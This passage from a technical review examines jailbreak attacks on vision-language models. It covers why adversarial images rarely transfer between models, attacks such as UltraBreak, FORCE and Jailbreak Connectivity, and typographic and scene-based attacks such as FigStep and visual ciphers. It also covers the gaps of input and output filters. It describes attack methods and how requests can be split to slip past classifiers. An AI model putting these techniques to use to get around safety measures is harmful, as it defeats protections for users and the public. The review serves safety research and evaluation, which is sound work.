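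Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, only that a serious effort mostly failed to find them.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Text jailbreaks do transfer between language models, and adversarial images transfer between image classifiers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation for why jailbreak images behave differently. It rests on five premises:

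1. Networks trained on similar data for similar tasks give similar outputs for the same input.
2. Their internal vectors can nevertheless be arranged quite differently, because training rewards the output and does not fix the directions used inside.
3. A change to the input therefore affects both networks in a similar way, so it transfers.
4. A change to one network's internal vectors has the same effect in another only if the two arrangements are aligned.
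5. In a multimodal model, text is the input, and an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal vectors.

The third and fourth premises follow from a simple mathematical model. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries and takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network applies an invertible matrix to the internal vectors and adjusts its weights to compensate:

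φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀ w

The two matrices cancel, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x). Both networks compute the same function, so any change to x changes both outputs by the same amount.

Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal vector. In the first network, this changes the output by w · δ. In the second, the change is w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ). If the attacker can add a vector of length at most ε, the best choice against the first network points along w:

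δ = ε w / ‖w‖

The outputs then change by ε‖w‖ in the first network and by ε w · (Qw) / ‖w‖ in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives the transfer ratio, the share of the attack's effect that carries over:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a rotation or reflection, Qw has the same length as w, so R = cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In two dimensions, a rotation of 60° preserves half the effect, 90° removes it, and 120° makes the attack push the output in the wrong direction.

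Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If Q is random, R averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its typical size, ignoring the sign, is roughly

√( 2 / (πH) )

The language models with seven or eight billion parameters that Gupta and colleagues tested have vectors of 4,096 entries. For H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2 / 12,868), or about 0.012. An attack built for one network would typically keep about 1% of its effect on the other, and half the time that effect would be in the wrong direction. The paper bounds the probability that R is at least t in size by 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2), which is less than three in a billion for t = 0.1.

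Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Near-copies such as those in the 2024 study differ by much less, so the 1% figure illustrates how misalignment can defeat an attack but is not a prediction for any particular pair of models.

### Testing the premises

Gupta and colleagues tested whether perturbations of pixels and of internal vectors transfer between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The pixel perturbations transferred, but the vector perturbations mostly did not. Some vector perturbations did transfer in the first layer, where the networks had had the least opportunity to diverge.

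The experiments on language models used a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 freely chosen vectors placed before the words of the request. This is close to what an image contributes in a LLaVA-type model. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on a separately developed model, but they often worked between fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. The average cosine similarity between the activations of two fine-tuned versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for separately developed models. Some separately developed pairs still had a CKA score of up to 0.99. This is expected from the argument, because CKA, the measure introduced in the previous section, is unaffected by rotation and can be high when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern but in different directions.

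The researchers also computed text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them without an image on 14 others, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer tended to be stronger between models that shared a language model, while the encoder hardly mattered.

To find out where image attacks fail to transfer, the researchers ran 100 small photographs through the models and compared the vectors at several points. Just after the projector, no two models represented the photographs similarly. By the last layer, models that shared a language model had become similar again. The researchers then bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the projected image vectors directly, and these vectors did jailbreak other models. They conclude that image attacks fail to transfer because each model's projector turns the same picture into different vectors. This is consistent with the failure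 on the two-stage model, whose projector had been trained differently. An ordinary attacker, who controls only the pixels, cannot use the bypass.

### Is an image really a representation?

The fifth premise is the weakest. An attacker changes pixels, which are an input to the complete model, and every model receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues counted pixel changes as attacks on the input in the experiment on image classifiers. They justify treating images differently here by focusing on the language model, which receives vectors that no text could produce.

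The failures can be explained without this premise. The mathematical model guarantees transfer only if both networks compute the same function on the altered input. Two multimodal models may produce similar outputs for ordinary photographs but different outputs for an optimised image unlike anything in their training data.

There is direct evidence that jailbreak images depend on fine details of one model. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) optimised images on LLaVA-1.5, then slightly changed either the pixels or the model's weights. Changing the weights by as little as 0.0002 was enough to make an image fail on the model it was designed for. As optimisation continued, success also depended more on fine pixel patterns and less on broad shapes. Such an image is unlikely to work after the model has had a few more rounds of training, and even less likely to work on a different model.

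Misperception attacks also count against the idea that projectors stop jailbreak images from transferring. These attacks change pixels and pass through the same encoders and projectors, yet they still transfer. This is probably because every projector has learned to translate the encoder's vectors for a panda into something its language model can describe as a panda. Training leads the models to describe a panda the same way even if they use different vectors, but nothing in training makes them respond the same way to an arbitrary pattern that suppresses refusals in one of them. On this view, an image transfers to the extent that it relies on something many models have learned to recognise.

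Chameleon has no separate encoder and no LLaVA-style projector, yet according to Gupta and colleagues, the jailbreak images that Rando and colleagues computed for it in 2024 transferred poorly between Chameleon models. A projector therefore cannot be the only obstacle to transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent images too differently from one another, but they did not measure this.

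### Four attacks that report transfer

Four later attacks appear to contradict the negative results. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines an image with two text attacks, but also tests the image by itself. UltraBreak, from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a single image for all requests. Lin and colleagues developed FORCE from their findings about fragile images. The most recent attack, from *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), was published in October.

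| Attack | Computed on | One image for many requests | Other advantages | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Faceted Attack, image only | MiniGPT-4 | Yes | None | People |
| UltraBreak | Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | Added wording in the request | HarmBench classifier |
| FORCE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | No | Up to 100 images per request | HarmBench classifier and a check for refusal phrases |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | Qwen3-VL-8B | In one test | Classifiers trained on the target's behaviour | GPT-6 |

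The HarmBench classifier is an open language model trained to decide whether an answer really carries out a harmful request. None of the four used the judge from the 2024 study, so small differences between their success rates mean little.

### What the image contributes

In Multi-Faceted Attack, Yang and colleagues change an image's pixels until the encoder and projector turn it into vectors close to those of a written instruction to ignore safety rules. They do not optimize the image to produce a particular answer. The method is an embedding attack like those in the previous section, with a text as its target.

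On the five open models not used to compute the image, the average success rate rose from 14.5% without an attack to 53.5% with the image. The rate rose from 25% to 85% on mPLUG-Owl2 and from 5% to 47.5% on NVLM-D-72B, but only from 10% to 17.5% on Llama 3.2. The rates for individual models are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 requests, so the increase on Llama 3.2 would be three answers.

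Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar encoders across the industry. That is plausible for an attack that matches embeddings, and it need not conflict with the finding that sharing an encoder did not help images transfer when they were optimised for a model's answers. The better-known success rates in their paper, 58.5% over 17 models and about 52% over nine commercial ones, are for the full attack, which combines the image with text that asks for two opposing answers and a string that misleads content filters. Text alone can be very effective on some of these models. An earlier text attack succeeded in 97.5% of cases on Grok-2-Vision, compared with 90% for the full attack.

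UltraBreak keeps the whole picture free to change but discourages fragile solutions. During the optimisation it shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random, and it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also relaxes the usual demand for exact words. For each position t in the answer, let μₜ be the average of all the vocabulary's word vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token. Let eₜ be a weighted average of the word vectors in the remaining part of the target answer. With T positions in the answer, the attack minimises

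(1/T) Σₜ ( 1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ) )

together with the penalty on the pixels. An answer that starts with a different word of similar meaning can therefore still count as progress.

The request also contains an instruction about how the answer should begin. Cui and colleagues tested this wording without the image, so its effect can be separated from the image's. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, in per cent.

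| Model | Plain request | Added wording | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (attacked directly) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounts for nearly all of the jailbreak's success. The image makes a large difference on the other three models that were not used to compute it. The rise from 2% to 30% on GLM is good evidence of transfer between unrelated models, because GLM and the Qwen models come from different developers.

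The choice of baseline matters even more on SafeBench, a set of less extreme requests. GLM complied with 46% of the plain requests, 8% of those with the added wording, and 66% of those with both the wording and the image. Adding the image raises compliance by 58 percentage points over the wording alone, but the wording and image together raise it by only 20 points over the plain requests.

The test did not pair the added wording with an ordinary photograph, and adding any picture might weaken refusals. Another experiment suggests this is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Cui and colleagues optimised an image without the random transformations and the pixel penalty, and on AdvBench it succeeded in only 2% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM, so the kind of picture clearly mattered.

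### More attempts and more information

FORCE makes a jailbreak image less fragile in two ways. It searches for images whose neighbours also work despite producing different early-layer activations, and it weakens fine pixel patterns that have too much influence on the result. In the main tests, the attacker can try up to 100 images per request, and one success is enough.

Under these conditions, FORCE's success rate on a set of 100 malicious requests was 69% on LLaVA-1.6, 92% on InstructBLIP and 64% on Idefics3, compared with 61%, 84% and 53% for ordinary projected gradient descent. With only one image per request, FORCE's rates were 26%, 55% and 42%. On the better-protected Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2, it reached 11% and 2% with 100 attempts, and 4% and 1% with one.

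Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to architecture, describing the second group as early-fusion models, which process images and text in one shared space. But Qwen2.5-VL has a separate vision encoder, and weak refusal training explains the high rates at least as well. In Cui and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21% of AdvBench requests when simply asked. FORCE reached 44% on the same set and model, with up to 100 attempts per request. Lin and colleagues mainly compare FORCE with ordinary projected gradient descent. That comparison shows that FORCE is the better attack, but not how much more often either attack succeeds than asking repeatedly with an ordinary picture.

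Jailbreak Connectivity gives the attacker information about the target instead. The method starts with two images, x₁ and x₂, that both jailbreak an open model for a given request. It then optimises a third image, x_c, so that every picture on a curve between the first two also works:

(1 − u)² x₁ + 2u(1 − u) x_c + u² x₂, for u between 0 and 1

On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from a curve connecting two successful jailbreak images also succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same endpoints. This is consistent with the finding that jailbreak images are fragile, because such a curve can still be closely surrounded by images that fail.

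To choose a curve that also works on another model, Zhang and colleagues train two small CLIP-based classifiers on that model's responses to earlier attack images. One predicts whether the model will answer, and the other predicts whether its answer will be harmful. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights but must be able to query it and collect its answers. In the 2024 study, the attacker had no such feedback.

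Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on MM-SafetyBench, a set of requests in 13 categories from malware to financial advice. It succeeded in 70.0% of cases on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma-3-12B, which complied with only about 5% of plain text requests. Without the classifier that predicts refusals, the rates fell to 39.3% and 55.6%.

Feedback from the target cannot be the whole explanation, because FORCE reached 66.1% and 74.6% in the same test without it. Both rates are far higher than the 11% that Lin and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-VL. The newer test used a stronger surrogate, different requests and a different judge, any of which could have contributed to the difference. Cui and colleagues found that larger surrogates generally gave better transfer. The choice of judge may matter too, since they measured an average compliance rate of 35% on MM-SafetyBench without any attack, on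 an older group of models.

Zhang and colleagues also computed a universal image and tried it on 40 new requests. On average, it worked for 34 of them on Qwen3-VL and 22 on InternVL3.5. This test is small, but it is closer to the conditions of the 2024 study than their main tests are.

### Commercial models

The next table compares success rates on commercial models, in per cent. The FORCE results are for the set of 100 malicious requests.

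| Attack | Target | Comparison | Comparison rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | GPT-4.1 nano | No attack | 26 | 39 |
| UltraBreak | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No attack | 28 | 42 |
| UltraBreak | Claude 3 Haiku | No attack | 6 | 16 |
| UltraBreak | GPT-5 | No attack | 24 | 26 |
| UltraBreak | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No attack | 30 | 20 |
| FORCE | GPT-5 | Ordinary gradient attack | 1 | 2 |
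| FORCE | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary gradient attack | 1 | 2 |
| FORCE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary gradient attack | 10 | 10 |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | GPT-5.6 | FigStep | 17 | 42 |
| Jailbreak Connectivity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | FigStep | 20 | 47 |

UltraBreak had some effect on small commercial models but essentially none on the two larger ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often under the attack than without it. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on commercial models, but this is a relative figure, so a change from one success in 100 to two would count as a 100% improvement.

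Jailbreak Connectivity is the exception, with success rates above 40% on models newer than those that resisted the other attacks. It compares its attack with FigStep, which writes the request into the picture, but gives no result for plain requests to the commercial models. FigStep is a poor substitute for that baseline because an attack can succeed less often than a plain request. On LLaVA-1.6, Cui and colleagues measured success rates of 48% for FigStep and 80% for plain requests from SafeBench.

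Some categories in MM-SafetyBench also contain requests that a model might reasonably answer. Cui and colleagues excluded legal, financial and health advice from SafeBench for this reason. Excluding the same three categories here lowers the average on GPT-5.6 only from 42% to 40%, so they do not account for the result. The rate was 21% for illegal activity and 44% for malware. These figures probably show a real weakness, but its size is uncertain because the baseline is missing.

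### How far the results conflict

The newer studies largely confirm the original finding for ordinary jailbreak images. Cui and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' method to compute an image on Qwen2-VL, then tried it on five other open models. The average success rate on AdvBench was 5.6%, compared with 6.0% for plain requests. An attack that optimised an image and a text suffix together did no better. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded in only 5% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL, even with 100 images per request.

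Universal jailbreak images can work on unrelated models, contrary to what was previously thought. UltraBreak is the clearest evidence, because it uses one image, needs no feedback from the target and includes a control for the added wording. The image in Multi-Faceted Attack also transferred without any change to the request. FORCE and the main version of Jailbreak Connectivity provide less evidence on this question, since they allow a different image for each request and give the attacker many attempts or information about the target.

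Gupta and colleagues had noted that the attacks in earlier reports of transfer used images with meaningful content, sought toxic text in general, or targeted one request at a time. UltraBreak is designed to make models comply with many requests, but its image may also have some meaningful content. When Cui and colleagues added the random transformations, shapes resembling letters appeared in the image, and the penalty on abrupt pixel changes made them smoother and easier to recognise. The researchers suggest that models respond similarly to these shapes because so many of them learn to read text in images. If so, UltraBreak and misperception attacks transfer for much the same reason: they use patterns that separately trained models have all learned.

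Researchers could test this directly by running the UltraBreak image on the Prismatic models, whose encoder, projector and language model can be changed one at a time. As controls, they would pair the same added wording with an ordinary photograph and with a picture of similar letter shapes drawn without optimisation. If the drawn letters worked nearly as well, the attack would depend on what models can read in a picture, and optimising the image on a surrogate would matter much less.

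## Harmful requests carried by ordinary-looking images

An image can carry a harmful request even when the vision encoder encodes it correctly. A user can write the request into the image, or show something dangerous and ask a vague question about it. Neither method requires a surrogate model, gradients or a perturbation, and a person who saw the image and the question together could usually tell what the user wanted.

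Typographic attacks use writing to cause a mistake, whereas these attacks depend on the model understanding the picture correctly. The harmful meaning can enter in several ways:

- Rendered text moves the request, or its most incriminating words, from the prompt into the picture.
- A related picture shows the subject of the request.
- Context implies the request. Neither the text nor any single object in the picture names the harmful goal, and the model has to infer it from a scene, a code or a puzzle.

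Many attacks hide harm in both the text and the image. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 models, therefore labels how well the harm is hidden in each separately.

### Writing the request into the picture

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) rewrote forbidden questions as unfinished documents, rendered them in black letters on a white background, and added a neutral typed request to complete what the picture showed. They tested 500 questions on six open models, with five attempts per question, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. FigStep's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for typed questions. The increase varied widely between models, partly because one already answered 83.4% of the typed questions.

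A smaller test with 50 questions separates the picture from the wording. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Question in a picture, with a request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The same words worked much better on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 when some of them were in a picture. CogVLM's result is harder to interpret because the model handled typed questions badly and often replied that the image contained no such information. On LLaVA-1.5, the task also had to be presented as something to complete, because a question in a picture with a plain request to answer it never worked.

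Gong and colleagues conclude that the encoder's vectors match the language model's in meaning but not in safety. They plotted the last layer's activations for harmful and harmless questions. On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the two groups were separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were in pictures. On CogVLM, the groups overlapped even for typed questions. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, so they could hide a difference that the model still uses.

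### Related pictures and blank ones

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares images of written words with pictures of the same subject. Each of its 1,680 questions comes with a generated picture of its key phrase, an image of the phrase in writing, and an image that combines the two. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 41.0% for typed questions, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the written phrase and 72.1% with both.

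The averages include five categories, such as financial advice and political lobbying, in which the model answered at least 79% of the typed questions. In the other eight categories, the averages are about 11% for typed questions, 16% with the generated picture and 55% with the written phrase. Writing was much more effective than a picture of the subject. But the question also changes when an image is present, because it refers to "this product", for example, instead of naming the product. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of moving the key phrase out of the text, not how much an image adds to an unchanged request.

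In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept 750 harmful instructions unchanged and added either a blank image or a photograph related to the instruction's harmful keyword. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmful photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
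| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

Adding a blank image doubled LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers. For that model, most of the increase came from the presence of an image, regardless of its content. Gemini's rate without an image was zero in all five categories, which may mean that something other than refusal training stopped those requests.

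Li and colleagues suspect that training a language model on images makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The fully trained version of LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 68.1% of the instructions with harmful photographs, compared with 62.8% for a version in which the developers had updated only a small set of added weights. MiniGPT-4, whose language model stayed frozen, gave harmful answers even less often, but it also started from a more carefully trained language model.

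The HADES attack combines a written keyword, a generated harmful picture and an image optimised by gradient descent. It succeeded in 90.3% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision. The optimised image puts HADES partly outside this section's definition.

### Is the encoder under attack?

Harmful requests carried by ordinary-looking images are arguably not attacks on the vision encoder. The encoder works correctly in all these cases, and a better one can make the attacks more effective. Gong and colleagues attribute FigStep's lower success on one version of MiniGPT-4 to the model's failure to understand the instructions. Li and colleagues had to query open models repeatedly until the models read the keyword correctly. A robust encoder, which keeps its output stable under small pixel changes, would still pass on large printed letters. Users can also disguise requests in text alone,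 with ciphers or invented scenarios, and people don't usually call those attacks on the tokenizer.

The opposing argument, that the image route itself matters, rests on the typed control in FigStep. If a model refuses certain words when they are typed but complies when they arrive through the encoder, its refusal training on text may not fully carry over to images. Gong and colleagues also computed noisy-looking images whose embeddings matched those of their images of written text. On three topics, the noisy images succeeded in 80%, 38% and 80% of cases on MiniGPT-4, compared with 82%, 38% and 86% for the readable versions. Images that looked different but had similar embeddings were therefore nearly equally effective, which suggests that the weakness lies in how the language model treats those embeddings.

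The disagreement is partly about words, but part of it can be tested. If a model complies equally often with a disguised request in text and in an image, its refusal training is generally weak against disguised requests. If it complies more often with the image, it also has a weakness specific to vision. Changing the encoder alone would not be an obvious remedy in either case.

### The same disguise in text and in images

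*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) makes this comparison on six recent models, using four kinds of disguise and 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A visual cipher replaces the words of a request with symbols and supplies a key. Object replacement swaps a dangerous object for a harmless one, and the rest of the scene shows what it stands for. Text replacement does the same with a word on a book cover or a sign. Visual riddles use analogies to lead the model to a forbidden concept.

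Each attack has a text version, and the two replacement attacks share the same one. The table gives success rates in per cent. An answer counted as a success only if a majority of three judge models rated it complete and usable. Cipher and replacement attacks counted as successful if at least one of five attempts succeeded, and riddle attacks if any combination of the available riddles worked.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
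|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cipher | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Visual cipher | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Replacement in text | 8.1 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| Object replacement | 4.1 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| Text replacement in images | 12.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 14.4 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Text riddle | 39.6 | 67.9 | – | 24.5 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
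| Visual riddle | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 38.4 | 29.6 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the systematic gap between text safety and image safety that Azulay and colleagues describe. The visual version of an attack succeeded more often than the text version in only 11 of the 23 possible comparisons, and some of those differences are small. GPT-5.2's rise from 5.7% to 8.2% on ciphers, for example, is a difference of about four requests. GPT-5.2 resisted most of the attacks, and the most successful one against it used text. Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen models complied with most cipher requests in either form, so their problem is with ciphers in general.

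The clearest evidence for a gap is Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour on ciphers. It refused 95.2% of individual attempts with the text cipher but only 45.8% with the visual one. It also misunderstood 37.2% of the visual attempts, compared with 0.6% of the text ones. Of the attempts it understood, it complied fully with about 21% of the visual ones and 4% of the text ones. The two ciphers are closely matched, with the same division into words, the same kind of key and nearly the same instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse with replacement in images than in text, but that comparison is looser because a photograph of a scene and a few written sentences give different clues.

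Visual riddles were less effective attacks than text riddles on all five models that received both. The researchers attribute this to models misunderstanding the riddles, which Claude did in 37.1% of attempts with text riddles and 67.8% with visual ones. They warn that better visual reasoning could make such attacks more dangerous, which is plausible. But misunderstanding does not explain the whole difference, because when Claude did not misunderstand, it fully complied with about 35% of text riddles and 17% of visual ones. The visual riddles it solved may have been unusually obvious, which would also have made them easier to refuse.

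At least some models refuse a disguised request in text but comply with a closely matched one in images. Whether a model does so depends on the disguise, and models are not generally worse at refusing requests in images than in text. An attack's novelty doesn't seem to matter much. FigStep was more than two years old at the time of the same tests, yet it succeeded in 45.9% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly more than the visual cipher. It reached only 3.8% on GPT-5.2. HADES averaged 13.2% over the six models.

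### Which property of the image matters?

Attack images differ from ordinary photographs in many ways. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, an October study of 313 harmful requests and five main models, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of these differences. They measured each image's layout, how much fine detail it contained, where its parts came from, and how closely it related to the request. They attributed a change in attack success to a property only when no other measured property had changed.

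As a first control, they sent the plain request alone or with a harmless, unrelated photograph. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B complied with at most 1.3% of requests in either case. Gemma 3 4B complied with 6.7% without an image and 4.8% with one, while GLM-4.1V-Thinking's rate rose from 8.6% to 10.9%. The large effect that Li and colleagues found for blank images in 2024 did not appear in these newer models, at least with ordinary photographs.

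An attack called CS-DJ splits a request into written pieces and places them in a grid among distracting pictures. Its success rates ranged from 28% to 84%. The attack also includes its own typed text, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the image from that of the rest of the input.

The later experiments keep the text and the written tiles fixed and change only the other nine tiles in the grid. Results for Qwen3-VL-8B are below. The refusal rates come from a simple search for typical refusal phrases.

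| Content of the nine tiles | Success | Apparent refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 19% | 69% |
| Unrelated photographs | 24% | 44% |
| Scenes generated for the request | 29% | 50% |
| Scenes generated for other requests | 17% | 64% |

The last two conditions use the same collection of generated scenes, so the amount of detail and the source of the pictures stay the same, and only the pairing of scenes with requests changes. Averaged over three answers per request, breaking the pairing lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. When a second model judged the answers, the drop was 20.8 points.

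The scenes made for other requests also did worse than unrelated photographs, and they coincided with many more apparent refusals. A related picture may help a jailbreak, or a harmful scene on the wrong subject may make the model more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues leave both explanations open. They found no significant effect on the other four models, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about six to ten points.

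The number of different pictures in the grid made no detectable difference. Whether the nine tiles contained one, three or nine different pictures, the success rate on Gemma stayed at about 46%. On Qwen it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which could be chance. This is evidence against the idea that visual variety distracts the model from the harmful request, though the effect of the number of tiles remains untested. The amount of white space in the grid had a larger effect, although nobody had set out to study it. On Gemma, a version with wide white borders succeeded in 60% of cases, and a version without most of the white space succeeded in 41%.

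These effects are about as large as the disagreement between judges, which typically reached about ten points and was 18 at most. Small differences between published attacks could therefore result from borders or judges as easily as from the idea behind the attack.

### Scenes that imply the request

Newer attacks rely more on the situation in the picture. In *Contextual Image Attack*, Xiong, Miao and colleagues (2025) placed harmful questions in plausible settings, such as a chemistry classroom where a teacher appears to ask them. The attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 91.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The question still appears in writing, but the setting suggests a legitimate reason for asking it.

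*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removed the explicit question. Its November benchmark has 75 scenes in five visual styles. Each picture shows the conditions before an activity, the activity in progress or its outcome, and the user asks the model to interpret or continue the scene. Attack success rates on eight models ranged from 45.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.3% on GLM-4.1V-9B, with 54.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Redrawing a photograph as pixel art or a pencil sketch made little difference on average, as expected if the model responds to the meaning of the scene.

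The threshold for success was fairly low. An answer needed three out of ten for harmfulness and three out of five each for relevance and detail. Claude's answers averaged 4.2 out of ten for harmfulness. The judge agreed with the majority view of three people on 92% of a sample of 50 answers, though the sample came from a related test on one model.

In that test, Wu and colleagues automatically turned existing harmful requests into scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with 6.8% of the original requests and 6.8% of the new questions when they were sent without their pictures. With the pictures, compliance rose to 88.0%, and to 94.8% after a step that checked whether the scenes were recognisable. The pictures clearly supplied what the questions left out. But without its picture, a question such as "what should happen next?" has no harmful content to refuse or act on. Testing for a gap between text and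 images would require a written description of each scene as a control, which this experiment did not include.

### When the danger lies in the combination

Some requests are harmful only when paired with a particular image. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to serve a dish shown in a photograph. The question is harmless if the food is fresh but dangerous if it is spoiled. Asking for a description of the spoiled food is harmless.

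Testing whether a model represents this combination is difficult because benchmark labels can often be predicted from the image or the text alone. Zhang and colleagues found image-only shortcuts in all five public benchmarks they examined. In one, each of the 578 images appeared with several requests but always had the same label. The researchers then built pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same photographs, which removed that shortcut but introduced one based on the text. With a grey square in place of the photograph, a linear probe still ranked a harmful case above a harmless one about 96% of the time.

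Their solution combines a safe and a hazardous scene with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act on it. Only the request to act on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses text alone cannot distinguish the two requests to act, so it ranks the unsafe case first at most half the time. The same rule still beats both descriptions and ties with the safe action, so its chance of ranking the unsafe case above a random safe one is

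(1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6, or about 83%

A rule that uses only the image has the same limits. A score of 83% on such a benchmark would therefore not be evidence that a model considers both inputs.

A linear probe on middle layers ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2. The models' activations therefore contain information about both the scene and the request. They need not contain a specific feature for the dangerous combination, because probes still reached 93.0% and 85.9% when the researchers processed the image and text separately and joined the resulting vectors. A probe can pick out the dangerous combination by giving one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act, since only that combination gets two points.

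By the last layer the researchers examined, the probes' success had fallen to 83.1% on Qwen and 55.6% on SmolVLM2. The relevant information may be harder to read out, or partly gone, when the model begins its answer. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the answers, so the link to unsafe behaviour remains a conjecture.

### Checking the answer instead of the input

Filters that examine the text and the image separately miss many of these requests. Llama Guard 3, a text safety classifier, flagged none of the questions that accompanied Wu and colleagues' scenes. ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images, would have blocked 21.8% of the pictures. Harmless content can also trigger filters. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the provider's interface intercepted all 313 requests whose grids contained random noise, 41.5% of those with related scenes and 1% of those with scenes made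 for other requests. A low attack success rate on a commercial model may therefore reflect a filter around the model as much as the model's own refusals.

A common reply to all these attacks is that they have to produce harmful text, so an output classifier, a separate model that checks the answer before the user receives it, can check for that text without recognising the cipher, scene or writing in the picture. The same argument applies to jailbreaks that use adversarial perturbations, since their output is also text.

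The direct evidence that output classifiers can detect these attacks is encouraging but limited. Azulay and colleagues ran a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the answers that complied and few of the refusals. Some of the answers it missed may have been harmless ones that the original judges had wrongly labelled as compliant. The researchers also cite earlier work on Constitutional Classifiers, which reported high accuracy in detecting unsafe output. Their own test covered only one attack, whose designers had not tried to evade the classifier. Distinguishing harmful answers from refusals is also easier than distinguishing them from helpful answers to legitimate questions about chemistry or security, which a deployed classifier must do.

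Output classifiers should work best when the answer is dangerous whatever the picture shows, as with instructions for making a weapon. But advice on heating and serving a dish looks harmless without the photograph showing that the food is spoiled. In such cases the classifier also needs the image and the question, and it may then make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

An attacker can also spread a request over several conversations. The automated attack by Wu and colleagues sometimes does this, sending separate scenes for different parts of a task and joining the answers afterwards. Their judge scored the combined answer, but an output classifier would receive one part at a time, and each part might look acceptable. They tested only input filters, so it is unknown how many parts an output classifier would have caught.

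## How an image shifts the model away from refusing

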